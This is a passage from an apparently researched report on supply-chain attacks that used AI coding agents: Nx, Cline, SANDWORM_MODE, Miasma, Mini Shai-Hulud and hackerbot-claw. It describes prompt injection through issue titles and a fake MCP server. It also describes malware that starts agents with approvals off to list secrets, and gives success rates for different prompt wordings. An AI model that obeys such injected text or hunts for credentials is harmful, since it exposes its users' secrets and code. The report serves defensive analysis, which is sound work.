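The script collected some data directly, using ordinary code rather than a language model. According to Kurmi, who published the script, it copied the computer's environment variables, settings where developers often keep passwords. It also obtained the user's GitHub token through GitHub's command-line program and copied the npm settings file, which can contain a publishing token.

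The script also checked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with approval requests turned off and instructed it to list files that might contain secrets. The script could then upload those files.

As in the Amazon Q case, the attackers presented the instruction as if the user had typed it, but a model could still refuse because the request itself looked suspicious.

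The script used the victim's GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded the stolen data there in an encoding that anyone could reverse. This meant that strangers could copy the data too. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, a later and more detailed analysis, suggests that the attackers chose this method to avoid setting up their own servers.

Finally, the script added a shutdown command to files that run whenever the user opens a terminal. Some reports say this crashed victims' computers, but according to the Nx advisory, the computer shut down only if the user entered their password when prompted.

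### From leaked tokens to exposed code

Wiz divides the attack into three phases. In the first, the malware published secrets belonging to more than 1,700 users, including over 2,000 secrets that Wiz calls verified. GitHub disabled the repositories at about 9:00 UTC on 27 August, after about eight hours. The number of people who ran the malware may be higher, because the script could not upload anything without a GitHub token. Without one, it may have left the collected secrets on the victim's disk.

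Hiding the repositories did not revoke the tokens in them. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked on the morning of 28 August, and almost 80% on the evening of the 29th. GitHub then revoked them in bulk, and by the evening of the 30th only about 5% still worked.

In the second phase, an attacker took advantage of this delay. Between roughly 16:00 UTC on 28 August and 02:00 the next morning, an automated program used stolen tokens to rename private repositories and make them public. Wiz eventually counted at least 480 affected accounts, two-thirds of them belonging to organisations, and more than 6,700 exposed repositories, over 700 of them from a single organisation. The repositories contained thousands more credentials that still worked.

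The third phase began on the evening of 31 August, when two compromised accounts published more than 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation.

Many employers did not know they were affected, because the first leaks appeared in employees' own GitHub accounts, which company logs did not cover. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations and says that the vast majority had received no earlier warning.

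GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) gives a separate count. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked credentials and keeps copies of public GitHub data, including repositories that have since disappeared.

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| First phase: extent | Over 1,700 users | 1,346 repositories, 1,079 of them containing secrets |
| First phase: secrets | Over 2,000 "verified" | 2,349 distinct, about half still valid |
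| Second phase: private repositories made public | Over 6,700 | 10,767 |
| Second phase: secrets in those repositories | Thousands valid | 82,901, of which 11,168 valid |

GitGuardian and Wiz roughly agree on the first phase. GitGuardian found 2,349 secrets, about 1,100 of which still worked, while Wiz reported "over 2,000" verified secrets. These counts fit together if "verified" means that Wiz confirmed the secrets were real credentials, but not if it means that they still worked. The first reading is more likely, because Wiz's earlier report mentions over a thousand valid GitHub tokens and dozens of other valid credentials, which is close to GitGuardian's count of working secrets.

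For the second phase, GitGuardian's total is about 60% higher than Wiz's, and neither company explains the difference. Kurmi reports that attackers also copied organisations' repositories into compromised users' accounts, so one company may have counted copies that the other left out.

### How much the AI tools added

Wiz collected leaked data from more than a thousand victims and used it to trace where the AI search failed. Only about half of all victims had at least one of the three AI tools, most often Claude, so the search could not run for the rest.

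The attack could not use every installed tool, because some accounts had run out of credit and others had login problems or faulty MCP settings. Claude sometimes would not start in unattended mode until a person approved it.

Where the tools did run, Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. GitGuardian also found AI tools that refused to carry out what looked like credential theft.

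Almost a quarter of Gemini runs failed for a different reason. By default, Gemini's software restricts it to the folder it is working in, so it could not search the rest of the computer. This limit applies whether or not the model recognises a request as malicious. One quarter is a share of Claude's runs and the other a share of Gemini's, so they can't be added together.

Many of the remaining searches covered only the folder containing Nx itself. They produced the same 14 or 15 harmless Nx files each time.

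Wiz says the AI component took data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found more than 20,000 uploaded files, from 250 runs of the malware affecting 225 users. The files contained fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets, most of them for AI services, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or for cloud platforms, such as AWS and Microsoft's Azure. Wiz saw no successful theft related to cryptocurrency, although the first version of the instruction had told the AI to look for digital wallets.

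These figures also explain Wiz's early statement that the AI search had succeeded in "hundreds of cases", since a run that uploaded 15 harmless files could count as a success.

GitGuardian found an AI tool on 33% of compromised systems, compared with Wiz's 50%. The malware tried to use a tool on 366 systems, and 95 of them (26%) wrote the requested list of files. This rate may not be comparable with Wiz's "under a quarter", because Wiz does not define a "case". Wiz's figure may be a share of all the victims in its sample, including those without an AI tool, since its 250 runs would be just under a quarter of that total. If so, the search uploaded files for nearly half of the victims who had a tool, almost twice GitGuardian's rate.

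The samples were of similar size, so chance cannot explain why one had 250 successes and the other 95. Wiz had longer to collect data than GitGuardian, which published its figures on 28 August. The companies may also have identified AI tools and successful searches differently.

Either way, the AI tools' share of the stolen secrets was small. They accounted for fewer than 100 valid secrets, or up to 9% of the roughly 1,100 valid secrets in GitGuardian's count. Their share is less than 5% of the more than 2,000 verified secrets, but that total probably includes many that no longer worked.

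The samples may also differ, because Wiz's files came from just over a thousand victims, while its total of 2,000 secrets may cover all 1,700. Scaling the AI tools' contribution up to 1,700 victims would give at most about 170 secrets, or 8.5% of the total. With both corrections, the ceiling is roughly 15%. The true share could also be below 5%, because some of the secrets in those files were probably also in the environment variables that the script copied directly.

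One key to a company's cloud account may matter more than a hundred minor passwords, so a count of secrets doesn't measure harm. Some of the credentials the AI tools found were for cloud platforms, and nobody has publicly traced what happened to them.

In the second and third phases, the attackers exposed private repositories using GitHub tokens that the script had collected without AI. Every victim in Wiz's count had already lost such a token, because the script needed it to upload anything. The attackers could therefore have reached the thousands of exposed repositories, and the 11,168 valid secrets that GitGuardian found in them, even if no AI tool had followed the attackers' instructions.

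Using AI may have reduced the damage. Wiz thinks the attackers wanted flexibility and a method that security software might not recognise, but that this approach also gave the attack more ways to fail.

### Testing the instructions

The attackers changed their instruction to the AI tools during the evening. In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty examined 11 of the 19 malicious package versions and found four wordings of it, released over about two hours. Wiz had identified at least three. McCarty is head of research at Safety, a company that sells a filter for malicious packages. He ran each wording in Claude and Gemini on an isolated Mac, with the same approval settings the malware used.

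| Instruction, in outline | Gemini's success rate | Claude's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First: look for cryptocurrency wallets and keys | 100% | 0% |
| Second: list text files as part of a supposedly authorised security test | 50% | 100% |
| Third: list text and settings files, with no such pretext | 0% | 20% |
| Fourth: a narrower search for settings files | 50% | 50% |

No wording worked reliably on both tools, and the same wording could succeed on one run and fail on the next. With the third wording, Claude produced a list in two of ten runs. McCarty concluded that the attackers had not tested their later wordings properly and were in effect experimenting on their victims. He also thought that relying on prompts had limited the attack. This conclusion is more credible because Safety would have gained more from presenting the AI component as formidable.

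But his percentages are rough. He used one computer, did not test Amazon Q, and gave the number of runs for only some of the combinations. For the fourth wording, he wrote that Gemini created the file in two of five runs and that Claude seemed to find 89 files every time, but he listed both at 50% in his summary.

McCarty's large file counts also need careful interpretation. Claude listed 181,071 files in response to the second wording, and Gemini once listed about 408,000. McCarty describes these as files with potential credentials, but the tools selected them largely by name and type. In the real attack, Wiz found fewer than 100 working secrets in 20,000 files.

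Wiz reports that the second wording, which used a security-test pretext, led to more refusals, but Claude never refused it in McCarty's test. Victims may have had different versions of Claude, or McCarty may have made too few runs to see a refusal. Wiz's evidence is better for establishing what happened in the attack because it comes from victims' own computers. McCarty's test is more useful for comparing the wordings because he kept the computer and the task the same.

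The test cannot give an overall success rate, because that depends on how many victims received each wording. The newest release of Nx carried the fourth wording for the last two hours before npm removed it, so people who installed Nx late in the evening probably received that wording.

### The intrusion Google attributes to UNC6426

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes the most serious known consequence for a single company. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated a break-in at an unnamed organisation. The break-in began when an employee opened a code editor with the Nx Console extension. The extension installed the malware, which Google calls QuietVault and which published the employee's GitHub token.

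Someone used the token to enter the company's GitHub account later that day. Two days after the infection, an intruder whom Google labels UNC6426 began searching the account with a tool that extracts secrets from build systems. The tool found credentials for an automated account that could deploy software to the company's AWS systems and create new roles there. Less than 72 hours after the token theft, the intruder used those credentials to create an administrator role.

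With that role, UNC6426 copied files from the company's cloud storage, shut down production servers and databases, and decrypted application keys. It also renamed all of the company's internal GitHub repositories and made them public. The company detected the intrusion after three days and quickly removed the intruder's access.

Google attributes the original Nx compromise to an unknown group, not to UNC6426. Because the stolen tokens were on public pages, UNC6426 need not be the group that stole them. UNC6426 renamed the repositories in the same style as the attacker in the second phase described by Wiz, which suggests a connection, but Google does not attribute the other exposures to UNC6426.

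Google's report is inconsistent about the role of AI. According to the text, QuietVault used an AI tool on the employee's computer "to attempt" a search, but according to a diagram, the malware obtained the GitHub and npm keys using AI that "assisted with identifying files of interest".

Kurmi's analysis of the code shows that the script took GitHub tokens and npm settings with ordinary commands, whether or not an AI tool was present. Google does not identify any file that the AI tool found, or any later step that depended on such a file. The stolen GitHub token and the excessive permissions in AWS are enough to explain the break-in.

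There is no evidence that the AI tool listed a file that helped the intruder, though Google's account does not rule it out. Google's recommendations mainly address other causes. According to Google, a token with narrower permissions would have limited the intruder's movements, and the attack would have been much slower or impossible if the intruder had been unable to create administrator roles.

The QuietVault malware tried to use an AI tool to search compromised systems, but the known break-in did not need that search. Summaries can overstate the tool's role. Mandiant's review of attackers' use of AI, for example, cites a QuietVault case as an instance of intruders "relying" on AI tools inside the systems they have compromised.

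### Whether it was the first "AI-weaponised" attack

The label comes from SecurityWeek's *Hackers Target Popular Nx Build System in First AI-Weaponized Supply Chain Attack*, which cites StepSecurity. In a post for StepSecurity, Kurmi calls the incident the first known case of attackers turning developers' AI assistants into tools for supply-chain exploitation. But later in the post, Kurmi calls it "one of the first documented cases" of malware using such assistants for reconnaissance and mentions the Amazon Q incident as part of a broader trend.

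Malware had used a language model before the Nx attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that Google first saw malware query a language model in a live operation in June 2025, when APT28 used LameHug. LameHug used a model that the attackers had chosen, while the Nx malware used AI tools that its victims had installed, often on accounts the victims paid for.

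In July, the Amazon Q intruder had already tried, without success, to turn victims' own AI tools against them through tampered software. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* claims only that the Nx attack "broke new ground" among malicious npm packages. The Amazon Q case does not contradict this, because that extension was not on npm.

The Nx attack is the earliest supply-chain attack in the public record in which AI tools on victims' computers are known to have carried out the attackers' instructions. This claim is somewhat broader than Snyk's. An earlier case could still come to light, particularly one in which the attackers did not publish what they stole.

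"AI-weaponised" fairly describes what the attackers tried to do, but it is misleading because they did most of the harm without AI. They got into Nx through a badly written build workflow, and a few lines of ordinary code collected the GitHub tokens they used to expose thousands of private repositories.

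## The Cline compromise that began with an issue title, February 2026

The Nx attackers stole a publishing token by putting commands in the title of a pull request, and a badly written workflow ran them. Five months later, someone apparently stole the publishing token of Cline, an open-source coding agent, by putting a plain-English instruction in the title of a bug report. Cline's workflow passed the title to an AI agent that could run code.

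On 17 February 2026, someone used the token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program on npm. For about eight hours, anyone who installed the program could also get OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they had not asked for. The attacker probably gained access through an AI agent, whereas AI tools added little to the damage in the Nx attack.

### Why an AI agent was reading Cline's bug reports

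Cline runs inside code editors such as Visual Studio Code, where developers had installed it more than five million times, and also as a command-line program. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, a public bug report or request, on the project's page. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that started Anthropic's Claude Code whenever someone opened an issue. The agent was supposed to examine the issue and write a first reply to save the maintainers work, according to *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026). Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in this arrangement later that month.

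Cline's issue-sorting agent could run commands, change files and browse the web, although its job only required reading issues, looking things up in the code and posting comments. The workflow inserted each issue's title directly into the agent's instructions, so the model received strangers' text together with Cline's own.

Cline had restricted the workflow's GitHub token, and the only secret the agent could reach directly was the key to Cline's Anthropic account. With these precautions, a stranger who took over the agent seemed able to run up Cline's AI bill but not to publish software.

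### From the title to the publishing credentials

The restriction failed because workflows in the same GitHub project share a cache, where they keep files to avoid downloading them again. Another Cline workflow published a test version of the software every night. It took some of its files from the cache and held the credentials for npm and two marketplaces that distribute the editor extension. Someone who could run code through the issue-sorting agent could therefore tamper with the cached files and wait for the nightly workflow to use them. Khan says a November 2025 change to how GitHub clears the cache had made such tampering much quicker.

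Cline published its nightly versions and regular releases under the same identities, so a credential stolen from the nightly workflow would also work for publishing an official release.

Khan tested the first step on a copy of Cline's project, using his own Anthropic key. Claude Opus 4.5, the model in Cline's workflow, ran the planted code in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made. The issue title made installing a package look like routine preparation for the agent's task. The harmful code was in the package's install script, which ran before the model could inspect it.

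### Unanswered reports and a token that still worked

Khan kept a record of his attempts to warn Cline. Michael Bargury recovered the attacker's deleted issue from the public archive of GitHub activity that he had used to reconstruct the Amazon Q incident, and published the results in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). The details of the release come from Cline's security advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces.

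| Date (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email | Khan |
| 2 January | Khan's test issues are visible to anyone in his public copy of the project | Bargury |
| 8 and 18 January | Khan emails a Cline developer, then messages the chief executive on X, and gets no answer | Khan |
| 28 January, 03:51 | An account called glthub-actions opens an issue with a planted instruction in Cline's real project, and closes it about five minutes later | Bargury |
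| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly workflows fail in an unusual way | Khan |
| 7 February | Khan emails Cline's security address again and gets only a ticket number | Khan |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline fixes the flaw about 30 minutes later | Bargury |
| 17 February, 11:26 | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 of the command-line program | OSV |
| 17 February, 19:23 | Cline publishes a clean version, and marks 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later | OSV |

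The release was possible eight days after the repair because Cline had deleted the wrong token. On 10 February, Cline told Khan that it had replaced the relevant credentials. The same day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX, one of the two extension marketplaces. He passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had replaced all its publishing credentials, that the old ones were no longer valid, and that users did not need to do anything.

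After the unauthorised release, Cline wrote to Khan again with a correction, saying that on 9 February it had deleted a different token and "the exposed one remained active". It conceded that Khan had warned it about this and that it should have investigated more carefully. Khan published these messages, which are good evidence because they embarrass Cline.

In its advisory, Cline mentioned a "compromised" token but didn't explain how anyone had obtained it. It also left out the AI agent, Khan's reports and the mistaken deletion. Cline published a post-mortem as well, and an extract in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* shows that it opens with much the same account of the release.

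The advisory is also confusing about the remedy. Cline wrote that npm publishing "now" used new credentials that GitHub issues for each build, which leave no permanent token to steal. But Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, a post for StepSecurity, reported that all earlier legitimate releases had already used this method. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, written for Endor Labs, concluded from the package's public details that Cline had adopted the safer method without disabling the older tokens. If so, the method gave no protection against someone who held one of those tokens.

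### What the release did to users' computers

The intruder added one line to the package, an install script that fetched the latest version of OpenClaw. Cline's own program was identical to the previous release, and the extensions for code editors were unaffected. OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, where it can execute commands and read files. It is not malware, although attackers have hidden malware in some third-party skills for it.

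Security companies disagreed about how dangerous this was. Likhith called OpenClaw a "particularly dangerous payload" because it runs a permanent background service through which an attacker could control the machine. Plate found that the script neither installed nor started that service, and thought the attack had "more the character of a prank". Plate's account is more convincing because it describes what this script did, while Likhith described what OpenClaw does once someone has set it up. Likhith also cited a critical flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but the script fetched the latest version in mid-February, so it should have installed a later one.

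Plate told users they did not need to replace their passwords and keys, but Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) recommended replacing any that were accessible on an affected machine. Snyk sells security tools for developers and discloses a partnership with Cline, though its more cautious advice did not favour Cline.

No one has publicly reported stolen data or damaged files. Cline said it had found no evidence that user data was exposed, according to the AI Incident Database. The known harms are the unwanted software, which had broad potential access, and the time people spent checking for and removing it.

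The figure of about 4,000 downloads comes from StepSecurity. It is plausible because Cline's program had about 90,000 downloads a week, or roughly 4,300 every eight hours. But the number of downloads can exceed the number of computers affected, because automated build systems download packages repeatedly and npm users can switch off install scripts, which would have prevented OpenClaw from being installed. The title of a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4k Developer Machines*, treats every download as a compromised machine.

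Microsoft's threat intelligence team reported a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations on 17 February and attributed it to the Cline release, according to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site unrelated to the Hacker News forum. This is separate evidence that the script worked on real computers outside the security companies' own tests. The quoted wording gives no number, so it cannot confirm the figure of 4,000.

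StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after publication. Like the malicious Nx packages, the release had come from an ordinary user account and lacked the signed record of how it was built. Despite the warning, it remained the current version until Cline replaced it almost eight hours after publication.

Cline's advisory rates the incident "low" in severity. Bargury objected that it was "as high as it gets", and OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists the release as malicious code. The low rating is reasonable for what the script did, but it is a poor measure of how serious the break-in was, because whoever held the token could have published something far worse. As Sarah Gooding of Socket put it, quoted by longform.social, "the attacker had the ability to install anything".

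### Whether the issue title led to the release

The beginning and end of the attack chain are well established. Bargury recovered the title of issue 8904, which contained an instruction to install a package. Anyone can check his finding against the archive. Several companies examined the published release, and Cline confirmed that an unauthorised person had used its token.

The instruction almost certainly came from Khan's tests. It used the same invented tool name as his test issues of 2 January, and Khan confirmed to Bargury that his test project had been public "until recently". Khan added a statement to his article when the release became news. Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* quotes the statement from The Register. Khan said he had tested only on a copy, and that "a different actor" had found his material and used it against Cline. He had an interest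 in denying that he was the intruder, but he also admitted that his work had supplied the attack, and nothing in Bargury's evidence contradicts him.

The steps in between are inferred. Cline's workflow started the agent for every new issue, so the agent very probably read the title. Bargury's report contains no log of what it did next. The best evidence that it obeyed the title is that the same model had followed similar text in all of Khan's tests, and that signs of tampering then appeared in the cache. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly runs failed in a way that Khan recognised as typical of Cacheract, a tool he had written and released to demonstrate attacks on GitHub's cache. When he published on 9 February, he called the issue-sorting agent the "most obvious path" but was not certain of it.

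Bargury was more confident. His first post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, described issue 8904 as the confirmed entry point. He had investigated with Raptor, a security tool based on Claude Code, which identified a suspect within five minutes. Khan then had to explain that two other accounts in the investigation were his own.

Bargury's later report has two problems. It dates the theft of the credentials to the minute when the issue appeared, but the nightly workflow ran at about 02:00 UTC, so an attacker relying on that workflow would have had to wait at least 22 hours. It also says in one place that the attacker's script could not be recovered and in another that it was. Neither problem undermines the finding that the attacker planted the instruction, but they make the report weaker evidence for what happened afterwards.

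Other accounts were more careful. Gooding used the word "Suspected" in her title, *Cline CLI npm Package Compromised via Suspected Cache Poisoning Attack*, and the AI Incident Database writes that someone "reportedly" exploited the agent. The Hacker News described Khan's chain and wrote that "this is exactly what happened", but the evidence it gave was that the token had been used, which does not show how the intruder got it.

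Even so, the route through the agent is the most likely explanation. Cline called the token "exposed" and attributed the release to its own failure to revoke that token on 9 February, while cleaning up after Khan's disclosure. The planted issue, the failed nightly runs, the anonymous email and the release also occurred in the order expected from Khan's chain. No source gives another explanation for the theft. A log of the agent's session on 28 January would show whether it obeyed the planted issue, and Cline and GitHub are the most likely to have one.

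The attacker's identity is less clear. Bargury concluded that the glthub-actions account probably belonged to a bug hunter, someone who looks for flaws in return for rewards. Whoever ran the account had tested a different flaw in a project belonging to the software company New Relic just before targeting Cline, and Bargury says New Relic had set that project up for bug hunters. The harmless payload is also consistent with a demonstration. But the account's name imitates one of GitHub's own services, and a bug hunter would normally send a report to the company. Nobody has shown that the same person opened the issue and published the release three weeks later, and a stolen token can be passed to someone else. Installing software on strangers' computers without their consent goes well beyond a proof of concept, whoever did it.

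### The dispute over disclosure

Researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it before they publish. Khan waited 39 days. Cline then fixed the flaw in about half an hour, which suggests that it could have done so at any time in January. Cline told him that its response had been "unacceptable" and that the fix should not have required public disclosure. Willison (2026) also blamed Cline for not acting promptly on a responsibly disclosed report.

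The attacker planted the instruction 12 days before Khan's article of 9 February, so the article cannot have given the attacker the means, although critics say that Khan did. Snyk's account obscures this by saying that someone exploited "the same flaw" eight days after the disclosure. By then Cline had removed the agent, and the intruder needed only an already stolen token.

The article may have prevented a worse attack. It led Cline to replace the credentials for both extension marketplaces, and Cline's later correction concerned only the npm token. If the anonymous emailer did hold a working OpenVSX credential, they could otherwise have sent an update to users of the editor extension, many of whom get new versions automatically.

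It is also possible that the publicity provoked the release. The token's holder had apparently done nothing visible with it before 9 February and emailed Khan the next day. The holder may have wanted to prove Cline's assurances wrong, but there is no evidence about the motive.

Khan's public test project is harder to defend. One commenter on Hacker News assigned him "at least some responsibility" for documenting the flaw where others could find it, while another noted that he had tried repeatedly to reach Cline. Keeping the project private would probably have hidden the wording that the attacker reused. The attacker may also have used Cacheract, which Khan had made freely available.

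Khan's tests saved the attacker some work, but the attacker might have managed without him. The security company Aikido had already published research describing the same mistake in other projects' workflows, and Bargury found three accounts trying similar tricks on New Relic's project. Cline had received Khan's private report almost four weeks before the attacker opened the issue, and acting on it would have prevented the theft however the attacker learned of the flaw.

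### Similar flaws in the AI companies' own projects

Cline had chosen to give its agent broad permissions, but research presented in August 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference, makes it harder to blame the incident only on one company's careless settings. Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked coding agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran with default settings in their own GitHub projects. He chose the agents' makers so that nobody could say the targets didn't understand the technology, according to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, notes by an attendee, Arent.

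Underhill (2026) reported in *Black Hat 2026* that a single issue from a stranger could be enough to start an attack. Meged demonstrated credential theft and, in Google's case, a way to tamper with published software. Google rated its flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and redesigned how its Gemini CLI decides what to trust when no person is present. In OpenAI's project, an attacker could leave instructions in a file during one stage of a job, and a second agent with more permissions would then trust them. OpenAI separated the stages.

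The results for Claude Code bear most directly on Cline. Khan had advised Cline to stop its agent from running general commands or changing files. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed command-line access from its own workflow after Meged's first finding, but he still extracted secrets through read commands that the product approved automatically. He found three flaws in succession, each after Anthropic had fixed the previous one. Removing tools from an agent therefore offers limited protection if the agent can still reach valuable credentials.

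Meged's research is a proof of concept. The three companies have fixed the flaws he reported, although Underhill warns that other organisations with similar workflows may still be exposed. Neither Underhill nor Witts mentions a real attack using these flaws.

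## Worms and automated campaigns against coding agents, 2026

The attackers who stole publishing tokens for Nx and Cline used each token to tamper with one project. A software worm automates the next theft by searching each infected computer for publishing tokens. It uses them to insert itself into the victim's own packages, which then infect the computers of people who install them.

Shai-Hulud, the best-known npm worm, hit roughly 800 packages in September and November 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *New ‘Sandworm_Mode’ Supply Chain Attack Hits NPM*. In 2026, several similar worms also used the coding agents on their victims' computers. Separately, a GitHub account that claimed to be an AI agent attacked build workflows, two of which ran AI agents.

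### Three ways malware uses a coding agent

Malware on a developer's computer can use a coding agent in three ways:

- **Stealing its credentials.** The malware copies the key to the developer's account with an AI company, and the thief can then use the account or sell the key.
- **Adding a command to its settings.** Many coding tools let a project's settings specify commands to run at set moments, such as the start of a session. The malware adds a command that launches itself.
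- **Giving the model instructions.** The malware puts text where the model will read it, or starts the agent with a prompt of its own, as the Nx malware did.

Giving the model instructions is prompt injection, but using a stolen key or putting a command in the settings is not. A stolen key works whatever the model does, and a command in the settings runs without involving the model, so a model that refuses malicious requests doesn't protect against either.

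News reports often fail to distinguish between these methods, partly because "configuration" can refer to two kinds of file. An attacker can tamper with a settings file, which contains commands for the agent's software, or with a file such as CLAUDE.md, which contains written guidance for the model.

### SANDWORM_MODE and its fake MCP server

In February 2026, Socket published the first analysis of SANDWORM_MODE, which is named after a setting in its code. The attackers had put 19 packages on npm under two publisher names. In *SANDWORM_MODE*, an analysis for Endor Labs, Raj (2026) found that the package names imitated popular ones, including claude-code.

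CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) explains how the worm works. When a program loads one of the packages, the malware collects npm tokens, cryptocurrency keys and other secrets. It then waits two to four days on a developer's computer, but continues at once on a build system, which may exist only briefly. The worm uses the stolen tokens to add itself to the victim's npm packages and GitHub projects. If it can neither spread nor send out data, it tries to destroy the user's files.

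The worm stole keys for nine AI providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also installed a fake MCP server and registered it as a trusted source of tools in Claude Desktop, Cursor, VS Code and Windsurf. The server's text contained a prompt injection instructing the assistant to read login keys, AWS credentials, npm tokens and other secrets and send them out without informing the user.

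Code analyses by several security companies provide good evidence that the attackers planted these instructions, but there is no public record of an assistant following them. CrowdStrike ran an imitation of the worm, but only to test its own alerts. How far the worm spread is also unclear, since all 19 packages came from the attackers' two publisher names and an infected package would normally belong to a victim.

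The lack of known victims is weak evidence that the instructions failed. CrowdStrike studied 14 of the worm's behaviours and found that only nine left any usable trace, and only two of those were distinctive enough to justify alerting customers. Coding agents routinely run commands, change settings and contact outside services, so the worm's activity looked like normal work. Because of the delay between the infection and the thefts, a company might also have deleted its records of the infection by the time the thefts occurred.

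The fake server may have added little to the thefts even if it worked, because the worm's ordinary code already collected npm tokens and other secrets and could also search password managers and notes. The attackers put SANDWORM_MODE on a public registry as working malware that anyone could install, though CrowdStrike calls it a "proof of concept for an emerging attack class".

### Miasma and the settings of five tools

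Miasma used settings files to run ordinary malware. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a change to a GitHub project that was labeled as a routine update of dependencies (outside packages) but updated none. It added a 4.3-megabyte program and set Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code and npm's test command to launch it. A developer could then start the malware by downloading the project and opening it in a coding agent.

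SafeDep found signs of the same attack in more than 120 repositories. It credits StepSecurity and JFrog with documenting another part of the worm, which spread through 57 npm packages. Neither number measures how many developers ran the malware that the attackers planted.

The Miasma worm used coding agents only as a way to launch itself, although SafeDep's title says it "targets" them. VS Code and npm's test command can run a program without involving an AI model. No model had to read or obey an instruction, so Miasma's GitHub attack is not evidence that prompt injection works.

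The developer often had to agree to trust the project first. SafeDep's *Configuration Files That Run Code* says that most tools that run a command when a folder or session opens ask for this trust once, before running anything. SafeDep adds that developers click through the question without reading it and that almost nobody reviews the configuration files. The best protection is therefore to check a project's settings before opening it.

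### One worm or several

The shared name "Shai-Hulud" has made separate attacks look like the work of one group. Mini Shai-Hulud comes from TeamPCP, a criminal group that steals data and sells access to companies' systems. The original Shai-Hulud preceded TeamPCP's activity, and the group borrowed the name, according to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026), a tracker kept by Rami McCarthy of Wiz. The tracker lists two alleged TeamPCP members, both from Perth, as arrested in August 2026.

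On 11 May 2026, TeamPCP attacked packages from TanStack, Mistral AI and other projects. Walton's *Mini Shai Hulud* (2026), a post for the security company Expel, reports more than 170 compromised packages on npm and PyPI. Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026) reports more than 400. The companies may have counted at different times or included different things.

Walton and Semgrep also use the name Mini Shai-Hulud for different attacks. Walton uses it for the May attack, while Semgrep uses it for an earlier attack on the PyTorch Lightning package and treats the May attack as its successor. Someone adding up figures from both could easily count one attack twice.

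The malicious Nx and Cline releases lacked the usual signed record of how they were built, and a check for that record had exposed them. TeamPCP got around this check by running code inside projects' own release systems, which then produced genuine records for malicious packages, according to ramimac.

Mini Shai-Hulud also interferes with coding agents. The security company Tenable found that it searches for the configuration files of Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and several other tools. Tenable says these files "tell AI coding assistants what to do", which could mean either commands that the tools run or instructions to a model. Walton reports that the worm adds hooks to Claude Code and VS Code so that it survives a restart. A hook is a command that a tool runs automatically, so this part of the attack, like Miasma, does not depend on a model following instructions.

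The reports describe several worms. The original Shai-Hulud and TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud are separate operations, while Miasma's npm packages and GitHub repositories belong to a single operation. Socket says SANDWORM_MODE resembles Shai-Hulud, but this is weak evidence of a common author because anyone who downloaded an infected package could study or copy its code. For the same reason, ramimac keeps a separate list of campaigns that share TeamPCP's methods but may be the work of copycats.

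### hackerbot-claw's attacks on build workflows

On 20 February 2026, someone created a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. Over the next ten days, it looked for projects with badly written build workflows and tried to run code in them. Sharma (2026) published the original report, *hackerbot-claw*, for StepSecurity on 1 March and later updated it.

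There is reasonable evidence that the attacker used AI, but less evidence that the AI worked without human direction. The security company Pillar Security considers it highly likely that the agent was autonomous, citing the account's public automation files and a scoreboard that recorded the result of each attempt. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, calls the account "autonomous or semi-autonomous". Both rely on material published by the attacker, who may have wanted to exaggerate the AI's role.

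In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper of Datadog, which makes monitoring software, describe the attacks on two of the company's own projects. They had access to internal records that Sharma lacked. Their report and Sharma's together cover eight targets.

| Target | Method, in outline | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Altered a script that the workflow ran | Code ran and sent out a token that could change the project | Sharma |
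| Akri | Altered a script that the workflow ran | Code ran | Sharma |
| Trivy | Altered a step in the build | Code ran | Sharma |
| datadog-iac-scanner | Put commands in a file name | Code ran and added a harmless branch | Hamsen and colleagues |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Put commands in a branch name | Code probably ran, judging by an unexplained pause of more than two minutes | Sharma |
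| RustPython | Put commands in a branch name | The system began to run the commands, but they failed | Sharma |
| ambient-code | Replaced the AI reviewer's guidance file | The AI refused twice | Sharma |
| datadog-agent | Put instructions in two bug reports | The AI refused twice | Hamsen and colleagues |

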